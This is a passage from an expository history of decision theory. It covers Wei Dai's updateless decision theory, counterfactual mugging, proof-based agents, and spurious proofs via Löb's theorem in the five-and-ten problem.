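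Any decision theory needs some restriction of this kind. A comment on a LessWrong post called *Problematic Problems for TDT* illustrates this with Alphabetic Decision Theory, whose followers choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. This terrible theory would do well in a world where Omega gave its followers $1,000 and tortured everyone else. Dai's game is less contrived. Omega's programs read a program, work out what it will do, and respond in their own interest, as one might expect of any capable programs that can read each other's code. They don't reward anyone for following a particular theory. If games like this are excluded, Yudkowsky's claim of reflective consistency covers only opponents who care what an agent does and not how she came to do it.

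## Updateless decision theory and the choice of what a program returns (2009–2010)

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai proposed about a week before Yudkowsky summarised TDT, doesn't use a causal graph. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm knows its own source code, S, and has a string of bits, X, that contains all its memories and sensory data. It must output another string, Y. It can't work out Y by running S, because the question is what S should be.

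Dai first considers what would follow if S, given X, returned Y instead of some other string Z. If a program P calls S as a subroutine with input X, it receives Y, and anyone who knows P's code can trace how this changes the rest of its run. Dai calls such effects the computational consequences of the choice. But P might instead call a different subroutine, S′, which always gives the same output as S. S's output then determines what P does, even though P never calls S. Dai calls these effects logical consequences. They also arise when S′ matches S on only some inputs, or returns only the first bit of S's output.

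In the twin dilemma, a program that represents the whole game calls S twice, so an agent can work out the result of cooperating by replacing both calls with "cooperate". Newcomb's problem is harder to handle because the predictor may use her own model of the agent, which contains no call to S. The agent then has to work out that her model and S will give the same output.

### World programs and mathematical intuition

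Most agents care about the physical world rather than abstract programs. Dai therefore treated the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine, and preferences about the universe as preferences about how that program runs. Dai listed translating human preferences faithfully into this form as a major open problem.

An agent won't usually know which program describes its world, so Dai gives it a list of programs, P1, P2 and so on. Its utility function U applies to a list of execution histories, E = (E1, E2, …), where E1 is a complete record of how P1 runs. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, it needs only a weight for each program and a utility for each history. The weights work like probabilities, but one can also read them as how much the agent cares about each program. The list could be very long. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed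 that every mathematical structure exists physically, and Dai thought a general decision theory should allow for this by default. The agent would then be trying to improve whatever parts of mathematics depend on its decisions.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule as a formula. For each possible output Y, the agent calculates

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

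and returns the output with the highest total. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world programs would have the histories E if the algorithm returned Y on input X.

All the difficulty is in M, which Dai calls the agent's "mathematical intuition". S really returns only one output, so M has to evaluate logical counterfactuals for all the others. The formula requires only that M's probabilities be nonnegative and sum to 1 for each X and Y. In Newcomb's problem, an M that makes a full box more likely when Y is "one box" will lead the agent to one-box. But an M that gives the full box the same probability under both outputs also meets these requirements, and an agent that uses it will take both boxes, as a CDT agent would.

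Dai was open about this. Nobody knew how to handle logical uncertainty, so Dai assumed that the agent had a subroutine for it, and described the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty as a temporary placeholder. McAllister notes that Dai generally supposed M could read the world programs' source code, but that the formalism doesn't specify this either. UDT at this stage was a precise account of what an agent should do with its logical counterfactuals once it has them. The first attempts to construct them used formal proof.

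### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first worked example came from Vladimir Nesov, who had posted *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) on LessWrong that March. Omega, whom you know to be honest, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails.

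Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. After the toss, paying only costs you $100. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 unless you paid, but you first hear of it after the coin has landed. Nesov also specifies that you will never meet Omega again and that the coin is deterministic, so you can't assume that another version of you is collecting the money in a different quantum branch.

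In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100 and Omega asks for it on heads. The world program runs once for each result of the toss, with equal weight. On heads, it calls S with the input "heads" and takes $100 if S agrees to give it. On tails, it calls a function that predicts what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that S would pay. The final balances, for a reliable predictor, are:

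| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

So the agent pays. Dai adds that, for this to follow, M must assign a sufficiently higher probability to the favourable prediction if the agent pays. With these payoffs, an increase of more than one percentage point is enough, because paying costs $50 on average and each added point is worth $50.

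An agent who first updates on the coin gets a different answer. Once she has seen heads, she gives tails a probability of zero and drops the last two columns of the table. She then compares only $0 with $100, so she refuses. Dai's agent never sets the weight of a program or a run to zero. It can ignore a program or run that neither calls S with its current input nor depends logically on the result, but the tails run does depend on the result, through Omega's prediction.

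Dai uses an urn with five red balls and five white ones to show that an agent like this can still learn. Before each draw, the agent gives the probability that the ball will be red, and its score rewards accurate probabilities. The world program runs through every possible order of draws, each time giving S the history so far. What S returns after one red ball affects only the orders that begin with a red ball. In those orders, four of the nine remaining balls are red, so the best output is 4/9. After a second red ball it is 3/8. A Bayesian would reach the same probabilities by updating, while Dai's agent reaches them by choosing the output that scores best across all the orders. The two methods give different answers in the mugging because the output on "heads" also matters in a run where the coin lands tails.

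Commenters on Nesov's post objected that another being, whom they called No-mega, might just as easily give $10,000 to anyone who would have turned Omega down. An updateless agent can't ignore No-mega after meeting Omega, because that would mean updating on the meeting, and No-mega's reward also depends on what the agent would do if it met Omega. Suppose the agent began with weight p on meeting No-mega and 1 − p on Omega's game. With Nesov's payoffs, a disposition to pay is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and a disposition to refuse is worth 10,000p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 33 percent. An updateless agent's choices depend heavily on its starting weights, and neither Dai's post nor McAllister's formula specifies where those weights should come from.

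### Two copies that must choose differently

In February 2010, Dai found a problem that the theory got wrong. Omega tells you that it has copied you and given each copy a number, 1 or 2. Yours is 1. Each copy has to choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing.

Under the original rule, the agent with input "1" considers what S would return on "2" if it returned A on "1". Suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, so the copies always match and neither can win. Suppose instead that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. Then S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, and the agent expects $10 whichever option it picks, so it might as well pick A. The copy with the number 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so they both get nothing.

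Dai had assumed that an agent which chose the best output for each input would end up with the best overall pattern of outputs. The repaired theory, UDT1.1, chooses the pattern directly. The agent sets its input aside and compares policies, which are complete mappings from possible inputs to outputs. Here there are four:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
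| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies are equally good, but both copies run the same code and break the tie in the same way. If they settle on the third row, copy 1 looks up its own number and returns A, while copy 2 returns B. In McAllister's notation, the agent finds the policy f with the highest value of

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

and returns f(X). It uses X only at the end, to look up its answer.

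The original rule could still work with a suitable mathematical intuition, M. If, under M, A wins for copy 1 and loses for copy 2, and B does the reverse, the copies will coordinate. But M would then contain the answer the agent was supposed to work out.

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a similar failure without any copying. Someone shows an agent the result of a coin toss and offers it $10 or $20. The agent gets the money only if a simulation shows that it would have chosen the same amount had the coin landed the other way. An agent using the original rule might choose $10 if it starts out expecting that it would have chosen $10 after the other result, because choosing $20 would then get it nothing. UDT1.1 compares "always take $10" with "always take $20" and picks the $20.

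The repair requires much more computation, because the number of policies grows very quickly with the length of the input. An agent with ten bits of input has 1,024 possible inputs and therefore 2^1,024 yes-or-no policies to compare. Dai presented this search as a simple definition and expected a practical agent to use a cleverer method.

Dai was also worried about agents who don't share source code or preferences. They have no common policy to choose, and may not order the options the same way when they break ties. Dai had hoped that agents could reach a good and fair outcome by each pursuing their own aims while taking account of the logical connections between their decisions. If this reasoning couldn't always coordinate two copies of one program, it seemed unlikely to be enough for agents with different programs and preferences. Dai suggested that such agents might need an explicit procedure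 for merging their preferences fairly.

### Choosing early and choosing logically

UDT combines two separable ideas. The first is that an agent should choose a policy based on what it believed before its observations. The second is LDT's basic rule, that the agent should treat its choice as determining a logical fact.

A causal decision theorist can adopt the first idea alone. If she chooses a policy before Omega scans her brain, and then keeps to it, she resolves to pay, because her policy will affect the scan and therefore the prediction. According to LessWrong, if Omega has already scanned her, she will resolve to refuse, even if she has not yet learned how the coin landed. Commenters on Dai's 2009 post made a similar point about programmers. A causal decision theorist with unlimited time could write a table listing her AI's response to every possible input. If she thought that Omega had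 made its prediction before she started, she would still write "give $0" for the mugging.

Choosing policies needn't involve simulations or logic, because it can be enough that other people know what the agent is like. In LessWrong's example, Alice says that if Bob steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only add to her losses, so under standard game theory she should let it go. But if Bob knows that Alice always follows through, he probably won't steal, and she may lose very little by having the policy.

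The second idea without the first gives an agent who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with her twin, but who updates on the coin before choosing. In the mugging, she knows that the coin landed on the losing side, and nothing that depends on her output can now bring her the $10,000. She refuses. The combinations look like this:

| How the agent chooses | Newcomb's problem, after the prediction | Mugging, scanned before she chooses a policy | Mugging, scanned after she chooses a policy |
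|---|---|---|---|
| Causally, after observing | Two boxes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Causally, by policy | Two boxes | Refuses | Pays |
| Logically, after observing | One box | Refuses | Refuses |
| Logically, by policy | One box | Pays | Pays |

TDT seems to belong in the third row, though LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* describes its answer as undefined. The same page reports that Yudkowsky recommended paying if Omega would repeat the game, since this would improve the agent's chances in the next round. A follower of EDT who was asked before the coin's result was known would agree to pay if she thought her decision was correlated with Omega's simulation, but she would refuse once she knew the result. Causal and evidential agents can also reach UDT's answer if they think they might be the simulation Omega is running to make its prediction.

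Someone could therefore accept either the argument for paying or the argument for one-boxing and reject the other. Nesov's defenders say that if you want to be the sort of person who pays after losing the toss, you have to pay when you lose. One commenter replied that the coin had already landed and there would be no second game, so paying could no longer improve anyone's chance of getting $10,000. Both sides accept the calculation of $4,950 but disagree about whether an agent who has lost the toss still has any reason to care about it.

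### A causal version and an evidential version

Dai and Yudkowsky also differed about how to treat the choice as a logical fact. After reading Yudkowsky's summary of TDT, Dai called it a "causal" theory and UDT an "evidential" one. Yudkowsky's agent performs surgery on the node for its output. To evaluate a strategy T, Dai's agent takes "S is logically equivalent to T" as a provisional axiom, then recalculates its logical uncertainties and expected utility without surgery. Dai thought this was simpler and asked what advantage the causal approach had.

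One reply used a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. Once in town, a timeless agent still reasons that if her computation had returned "refuse", he would have left her behind, because the rescue is downstream of the node she is changing. She therefore pays. An agent who has updated on the rescue and conditions on refusing will conclude that she keeps both her life and her money. But Dai's agent doesn't update on the rescue, so it pays too. The reply tentatively suggested that dropping the update might remove the difference between the two approaches.

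Drescher's digit-of-pi example is some evidence for this. His agent could infer the digit from her choice only because she had seen that the box was full. An updateless agent compares policies without using this observation, and gives the digit the same chance of being zero under each policy. It one-boxes because that policy makes a full box far more likely, and it has no reason to think its choice affects pi.

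Some difference remains. Yudkowsky had used surgery to stop an agent considering the second-best action, A6, from inferring that A6 must be at least as good as the best action, A7. Dai replied that the agent should assume that A6 has the higher expected utility, because a very similar agent facing the same decision would then choose A6 too. This seems right as a prediction about the other agent, but the assumption must not also raise the agent's estimate of what A6 would yield. In the evidential version, only the mathematical intuition can keep the prediction from affecting that estimate. Soares, in a remark quoted on LessWrong, said that Dai later declined to endorse reasoning with causal graphs and still hoped for a method based on conditioning a logically uncertain probability distribution.

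### When the coin is a digit of pi

In September 2009, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaced the coin toss with a digit of pi. Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because it is even, asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided that you would have paid if it was even. Nesov was challenging the intuition that a coin could have landed either way, while a digit of pi could not have been different.

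If Omega predicts the agent by simply running its code, an agent that can calculate the digit seems able to get the reward without ever handing over money. Its rule is to pay if the digit is odd and refuse if it is even. When the digit is even, Omega asks for money and the agent refuses. When it is odd, Omega runs the code, which calculates that the digit is odd and returns "pay", so Omega gives the agent $10,000.

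Nesov's Omega is harder to exploit because it edits the code before running it. The 10,001st digit is 5, so Omega might pay. The agent's program tests whether the digit is odd, and Omega replaces the result with "false". The edited program refuses to pay, so the agent doesn't get the money. Nesov thinks we do the same thing with an ordinary coin when we replace what the agent knows about the toss.

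The edit is simple only if the agent's knowledge of the digit is in one identifiable place. Nesov acknowledged that this knowledge might be spread through obscure machine code, and thought that the meaning of the problem would determine which parts to change. Dai asked whether the agent should also pay if Omega replaced the digit with the number 0, and how Omega would calculate what happens if 0 is odd. Nesov replied that the principle was the same but the surgery would be far harder, because so much else in the agent's mind depends on such a basic fact. In the same discussion, a commenter asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Multiplying digit by digit gives the obvious answer, 38, but a machine that multiplies in binary might never calculate 3 × 3 as a separate step.

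Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if the 10,001st digit were even, because the answer depends on how Omega edits the program. An agent that knew Omega's method would have a reason to rewrite its own code so that the edited version paid, and Dai inferred that no decision algorithm could be reflectively consistent on every problem of this kind. If Omega instead asks what the agent would do if told that the digit was even, there is a definite answer, which Omega can find by running the code on that input.

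Later in the discussion, Dai suggested that Nesov's case was really about an agent's uncertainty over its own source code. An agent that calculates "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or the agent is the edited copy in Omega's simulation. It should therefore act as if it doesn't know whether the digit is even, and pay. On this account, the agent can pay without believing that pi could have been different.

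In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (Slepnev, 2012), Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor, described an AI that can't calculate the millionth digit of pi but writes a program that can. The AI has to decide whether the program should pay when Omega asks. Making it pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI considers odd and even equally likely, so it should accept. But the program will find the digit easy to calculate, and to the program, Omega will seem to be asking for $100 because 2 + 2 = 4. If the AI wants its successors to keep to its own choices, they must keep using a "logical prior", a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements, even after they have worked out which statements are true.

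Some commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* doubted that an agent should go this far. One argued that an updateless agent learns from ordinary observations only where it is within a fixed collection of worlds, so it can compare policies across the whole collection without using those observations. A mathematical discovery, however, can change what the agent knows about the worlds themselves, including what a policy would achieve in them. This commenter thought the agent should probably not pay. Another pointed out that an agent who already knew 1 = 1 would never have agreed in advance to a bet against it, so even the argument from prior commitment works only for facts the agent didn't know when it made the commitment.

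The starting point matters outside Omega's games too. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012), two parties who want different things are building an AI together. They could fix the weight of each side's preferences now, knowing that the weights will probably look wrong once they understand the mathematics of their situation, or they could let the AI set the weights later, when it knows more. Dai also asks whether they should bargain as if they knew even less than they do. An agent can't go as far as ignoring all mathematics, because it needs mathematics to work out what each policy would do. UDT therefore has to use some of the agent's calculations and ignore others, but Dai's formulation has no rule for deciding which.

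## Proof search in place of a graph (2010–2014)

In August 2010, Slepnev suggested replacing Dai's unspecified mathematical intuition with a search for formal proofs. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) replaces the counterfactual "if I chose a, the outcome would be u" with a requirement that a formal theory prove the implication

A() = a → U() = u

Here A() is the agent's program and U() is the world program, which contains the agent and returns a utility. Both programs are deterministic, and the agent can read their source code. The arrow is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, which is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false.

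The formal theory is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the natural numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express claims about what a program returns and what PA itself proves.

Slepnev's agent searches every proof up to a fixed length, collects the theorems of this form, and returns the action from the theorem with the highest utility.

### Finding the agent in the world program

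For Newcomb's problem, let 1 stand for taking one box and 2 for taking both. Slepnev's world program has two steps:

- Put $1,000,000 in box B, or nothing if A() = 2.
- Return the contents of box B, plus $1,000 if A() = 2.

If A() = 1, box B holds the million and the program adds nothing to it, so U() = 1,000,000. If A() = 2, box B is empty and U() = 1,000. Both derivations are short, and neither depends on how A() works. The agent finds them, compares the two numbers and takes only box B.

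A commenter asked what the proofs add, since the agent could instead replace each call to A() with a constant, run the program, and see which constant gives the best result. That would work here, but not in the case Dai had raised, where the predictor uses her own model of the agent. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010), this model is a separate program, A2(), with the same output as A(). An agent that replaced only the visible call to A() would leave the prediction fixed and take both boxes, as a CDT agent would. An agent that can prove A2() = A() will derive from A() = 1 that A2() = 1, and therefore that box B is full.

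Nobody has to tell the proof-based agent where its copies are. Nesov thought it was a mistake even to write the agent's act as an explicit input to the world program, because this makes it easy to overlook the prediction of that act, which matters just as much. In his account, the agent starts out "nowhere and everywhere" and has to discover how the outcome depends on it. He called this ambient control. TDT needed someone to draw an arrow for each such dependence, whereas the proof-based agent needs only a proof. However, proving that two differently written programs agree can be very hard, and if a predictor is merely similar to the agent, there is no such agreement to prove.

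### Implications with false premises

Since the agent takes one box, the statement "A() = 2" is false. That alone makes both "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000,000,000" true. It isn't obvious why an agent that relies on such implications should choose well.

Slepnev's first reason was that the implication the agent acts on has a true premise, because the agent makes it true by acting. His second was that the agent can't prove absurd things about the other action. If it proved two different payoffs for two-boxing, it could also prove that A() ≠ 2, since the payoffs can't both be right, and from that it could prove that two-boxing pays a billion dollars. It would then take both boxes, so PA would have proved a false statement, A() ≠ 2. A commenter on the post turned this into a proof that, for the Newcomb program, the agent will find only the two intended implications. The argument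 assumes that the limit on proof length is high enough for the agent to find the absurd proofs if they exist.

The agent can't use this argument itself, because the argument assumes that PA is consistent, and Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. If the agent could use it, it would conclude that it will not take both boxes, and so prove the billion-dollar payoff after all. Yudkowsky had relied on an agent not yet knowing what it would decide. Slepnev's agent has its own source code and as much computing time as it needs, but until it has chosen, it still can't rule out the actions it won't take.

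The length limit is the weak point. PA can prove what any halting program returns by going through its run step by step, so a proof that A() ≠ 2 exists but is too long for the agent to find. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) calls the limit a magic constant that nobody can derive from the world program. Removing it is no better, since an agent that searches until it has a proof for every action might find a spurious one first. A proof that an action leads to some outcome is spurious if it is valid only because the agent does not take that action. For example, Slepnev noted that in a deterministic world, it is provable that a different choice would have made Santa Claus appear.

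A similar problem affects agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. One commenter on the 2010 post imagined a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. The agent's mathematical intuition assigns 99 percent probability to "action 1 yields 1" and to "action 2 yields 5", so the agent takes action 2. Both statements are then true as implications, the first because the agent doesn't take action 1. Checking Dai's M for accuracy would therefore not be enough, because an agent can take the worse action even if its intuition assigns high probability only to true implications.

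### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

The standard example of a spurious proof is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take $5 or $10, and the world program returns the amount it takes, so it should take the $10. LessWrong's wiki page *5-and-10* describes informally how it might fail. The agent supposes that it takes the $5, remembers that it always goes for the most money, infers that $5 must be more than $10, and takes the $5. Yudkowsky used surgery to prevent this mistake, but in the formal version every step of the reasoning is valid.

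It depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if PA proves "if S is provable in PA, then S", then PA proves S. PA can therefore prove "if S is provable, then S" only for sentences that it also proves, which is surprising because the implication seems harmless for any sentence S. To see why the theorem holds, suppose that PA proves "if S is provable, then S". Using Gödel's diagonal technique, we can construct a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then S".

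1. Suppose that PA proves L. Then it also proves the equivalent sentence, "if L is provable, then S".
2. PA can verify any proof in PA, so it proves "L is provable" as well.
3. Combining these, PA proves S. We assumed that S holds if it is provable, so S holds.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then S". That is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
5. Since PA does prove L, steps 1 and 2 apply without any supposition, and PA proves S.

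For the five-and-ten problem, let S be "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0", with both halves read as logical implications. Suppose that the agent's search would find a proof of S, if one exists, before any proof that taking 10 yields 10, and that PA can verify this from the agent's code.

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of S first.
3. It compares 5 with 0 and takes 5.
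4. The world program returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
5. The agent does not take 10, so the second half is true as well, because its premise is false.
6. So if S is provable, then S. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, and PA can reproduce it.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

Once the agent takes the $5, the implication "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is true, and the agent's proofs are valid. The mistake is to read the implication as describing what would have happened if the agent had taken the $10.

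The argument needs its assumption about the search. Without it, swapping the two actions would give an equally good argument that the agent takes 10, and PA would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, marks the steps in a similar derivation that go from "there is a proof" to "the agent will find that proof". These steps require the agent to know, for instance, that any proof that taking 10 yields 0 would come before a proof of any other payoff for taking 10.

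### An agent misled by valid proofs

Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs were a danger to UDT, and others on LessWrong asked for a formal example. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) gave one. The agent gets a utility of 5 if it returns 1, and 10 otherwise. A separate program, Q, gives the agent a proof to check. If the proof is valid and shows that some action yields utility u and every alternative yields at most u, the agent takes that action. If not, it solves the problem in some other way.

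Slepnev's Q searches through all possible proofs for a proof of one statement, X: "returning 1 yields 5, and returning anything else yields at most 5." If X is provable, Q finds a proof and gives it to the agent, which checks it and returns 1. The payoff is 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent returned nothing else. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if X is provable, then X" and therefore, by Löb's theorem, X itself. Q finds the proof, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

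The construction assumes an agent that will act on any valid proof of the right form, and a searcher that skips honest proofs. Nesov remarked that this bias is the only difference between Q and an ordinary search procedure, and that it is enough to make the preferred conclusion come true. So an agent whose mathematical reasoning is guaranteed to be valid may still choose badly.

The searcher doesn't have to be malicious. Slepnev imagined adding a long calculation to the part of the world program that returns 10. The honest proof has to include this calculation and gets longer, while the spurious proof doesn't need it and stays about the same length. A designer might innocently have the searcher start with actions likely to have short proofs, and the agent would then find the spurious proof first. A commenter asked whether someone could write a world program that would fool an agent that went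 through proofs in order of length. Slepnev didn't know. Another commenter made several attempts, but Slepnev questioned the reasoning in each.

Commenters also proposed giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that it could never prove that it would not take an action. This causes problems when the world contains more than one copy of the agent. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem intends to take both boxes, and the predictor's copy has an independent source of randomness. If the agent takes one box by accident, the copy has most likely still taken two, and box B is empty. One-boxing therefore looks bad, much as it does under CDT. If the two copies share one source of randomness, the agent evaluates one-boxing correctly, but as Slepnev observed, this amounts to telling the agent where its copies are.

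Slepnev's agent has this problem because it compares the action it takes with actions it does not take. In a note from a MIRI workshop, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein (2013) compared it with an agent that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described, which acts once it has proved that an action achieves some goal. With the goal "get at least 7", this second agent avoids the problem. It needs to prove only that one action implies reaching the goal, and it then takes that action, so the implication has a true premise.

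But a realistic agent would often have a default option and depart from it only for something provably better, which also involves a comparison. If the default is to take 10, the agent might prove that the default yields 1 and that taking 5 yields 5. It then takes 5, which makes the statement it proved about the default vacuously true. Fallenstein noted that Slepnev's construction extends easily to agents of this kind.

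### Doing whatever one can prove one will not do

Slepnev's 2011 post gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. To find out whether a statement is provable, the agent asks whether a program that searches for a proof of it would stop. It no longer needs a length limit, and it chooses in three steps:

1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a immediately.
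2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

The first step is the safeguard, which Slepnev called "playing chicken with the universe". Nesov had formulated it that April as an instruction to immediately take any action that implies absurdity.

If PA proved that the agent would not take an action a, the agent would take a, and PA would have proved something false. So if everything PA proves is true, the agent never has to act on this rule, and PA never rules out any of the agent's options, even though the agent is deterministic.

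In Newcomb's problem, PA proves the two intended implications from the text of the world program. If it also proved that one-boxing yields $42, it would prove that the agent does not one-box, because one-boxing cannot yield both $42 and $1,000,000. The agent's first step would then make it one-box, and PA would have proved something false. Therefore PA proves no second payoff for either action, and the agent takes one box.

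The rule also blocks the five-and-ten argument. PA proves from the world program that taking the $10 yields 10. If S were provable, PA would also prove that taking the $10 yields 0, and therefore that the agent does not take it. This would trigger the first step before the agent had compared any payoffs. We can no longer derive that the agent takes the $5 from the assumption that S is provable, so Löb's theorem does not apply, and the agent takes the $10.

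Slepnev thought the main gain was a clear notion of optimality. If PA proves a payoff for every action, the agent takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Optimality is relative to PA, but it does not depend on an arbitrary number in the code.

Benson-Tilsen objected that an agent with this rule seems to be deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and wasn't sure that an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule. A comment under Slepnev's post complained instead that an outsider could get the same effect by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA can't analyse. But this requires finding every copy of the agent in the world program, and anyone who could do that would already have solved the problem.

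Slepnev also removed the need for the oracle in *A model of UDT without proof limits* (Slepnev, 2012). The agent searches until it has found a proof of some payoff for each action. It then searches all proofs shorter than 10^L, where L is the length of the longest proof found so far, for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest payoff proved in the first search.

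Suppose the first search found a spurious proof that taking 10 yields 0. A proof has to state its conclusion, so L is probably greater than the length of the world program. The ordinary proof that taking 10 yields 10 is then short enough for the second search to combine it with the spurious one and prove that the agent does not take 10. The agent would then take 10, contradicting PA, so the first search can't have found the spurious proof.

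The guarantee fails if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the genuine one, though Slepnev had not found a natural problem where that happens. It also depends on how the world program is written, so replacing the program with another that returns the same number can break the guarantee. Slepnev was content with this. Every world program is a constant, so any two that return the same value are logically equivalent, but it would be absurd to treat all worlds that return 5 as the same decision problem.

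### Searching from the best outcome down

Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof-based UDT with no explicit chicken rule. Their algorithm has a list of possible outcomes, ordered from best to worst. It starts with the best outcome and asks, for each action in turn, whether PA proves that the action leads to it. It returns the first action for which the answer is yes. If there are none, it moves on to the next outcome. In the dilemma between identical programs, where the possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the search runs as follows:

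| Is it provable that … | Answer |
|---|---|
| cooperating yields 3? | No |
| defecting yields 3? | No |
| cooperating yields 2? | Yes, so cooperate |

The two negative answers need some defence. If PA proved that the agent does not cooperate, it would also prove that cooperating yields 3, and the first answer would be yes. Soares and Fallenstein rule this out with an argument, credited to Benson-Tilsen, that relies on PA's consistency. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action a. PA then also proves that a leads to the best outcome on the list, so the agent will choose during the first round of questions. It can't choose a, since PA has proved that it doesn't, so it must choose another action, b, that PA also proves leads to the best outcome. Since the agent does take b, it really gets that outcome. If PA does not rule out any action, every proof the agent finds is genuine.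 Either way, the agent gets the best outcome that PA can prove it would get.

In the five-and-ten problem, this agent first searches for an action that provably yields 10. A proof that taking 10 yields 0 would not stop it from taking 10, because it never compares the two actions' payoffs.

An undated set of slides by Slepnev, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, shows how the order of the agent's questions can replace the chicken rule. The agent and the world are sentences of PA instead of programs. In Newcomb's problem, the agent first asks whether one-boxing provably gets it both the million and the thousand. One-boxing never gets the thousand, so PA could prove this only if it also proved that the agent two-boxes. But the agent would one-box if it found a proof that one-boxing gets both. It next asks whether two-boxing provably gets it both sums. PA could prove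 this only if it also proved that the agent one-boxes, but the agent would two-box if it found a proof that two-boxing gets both. Neither proof can exist if PA is sound. The agent then asks whether one-boxing provably gets it the million alone. It does, so the agent takes one box.

Slepnev notes that these agents can also be formulated in provability logic, which deals only with general patterns in what a theory can prove about its own proofs. The results agree with those in PA, and a researcher can work out mechanically what such an agent will do, without a halting oracle.

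### The program that always returns Low

The argument from consistency covers an agent reasoning about itself, but Soares and Fallenstein show that the same algorithm can fail when used to evaluate another program. In their example, a program can return High, Med or Low, for outcomes of 3, 2 and 1 respectively, but its code always returns Low. We run the algorithm to find the program's best available action, and it happens to consider Med before High.

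The algorithm first checks whether PA proves that returning Med leads to 3. PA proves from the code that the program does not return Med, so by the principle of explosion, "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3" is a theorem. The algorithm then stops and recommends Med, even though Med would have led to 2. If it had considered High first, it would have recommended High, but only by luck, since that proof could have been equally spurious.

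For an agent reasoning about itself, recommending Med and returning Med are the same event, so a recommendation based on a proof that it does not return Med would contradict PA. Here the recommendation does not affect the program, which still returns Low, so PA's proof remains correct. The chicken rule would not help either, because applying it to this program would mean recommending Med on the basis of a proof that the program does not return Med.

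Slepnev had warned of this in 2010, writing that the approach explained only counterfactuals about oneself and would "fail miserably" if one agent used it to reason about another. The failure matters because LDT is supposed to identify which output of an algorithm would have been best, and we might reasonably ask this about a badly written algorithm. "It should have returned High" seems true and easy to justify from the payoffs, but proof search does not reliably lead to that conclusion. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that deriving the logical implications of A() = a was not obviously the right way to formalize counterpossibles.

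### What a known search order allows

Benson-Tilsen's 2014 result suggests that, for one class of agents, there is no more natural safeguard than starting from the best outcome or playing chicken, though both look like tricks.

The agent has finitely many actions and an oracle for provability in PA. For each action, it checks the possible utilities in a fixed order that PA can verify, and records the first one that PA proves the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility, breaking ties by a fixed rule. Benson-Tilsen assumes that the utility depends only on the agent's action and that PA can prove the true payoff of each action.

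Under these assumptions, the value the agent records for an action is either the true payoff or the first payoff it checks for that action. If it records anything other than the true payoff, PA has proved two different payoffs for the same action, and hence that the agent does not take it. PA then proves every payoff for that action, so the agent records the first one it checks. Its choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and the first payoff it checks for each action. Benson-Tilsen proves that these always determine a single action, which the agent takes, and gives a procedure for finding it.

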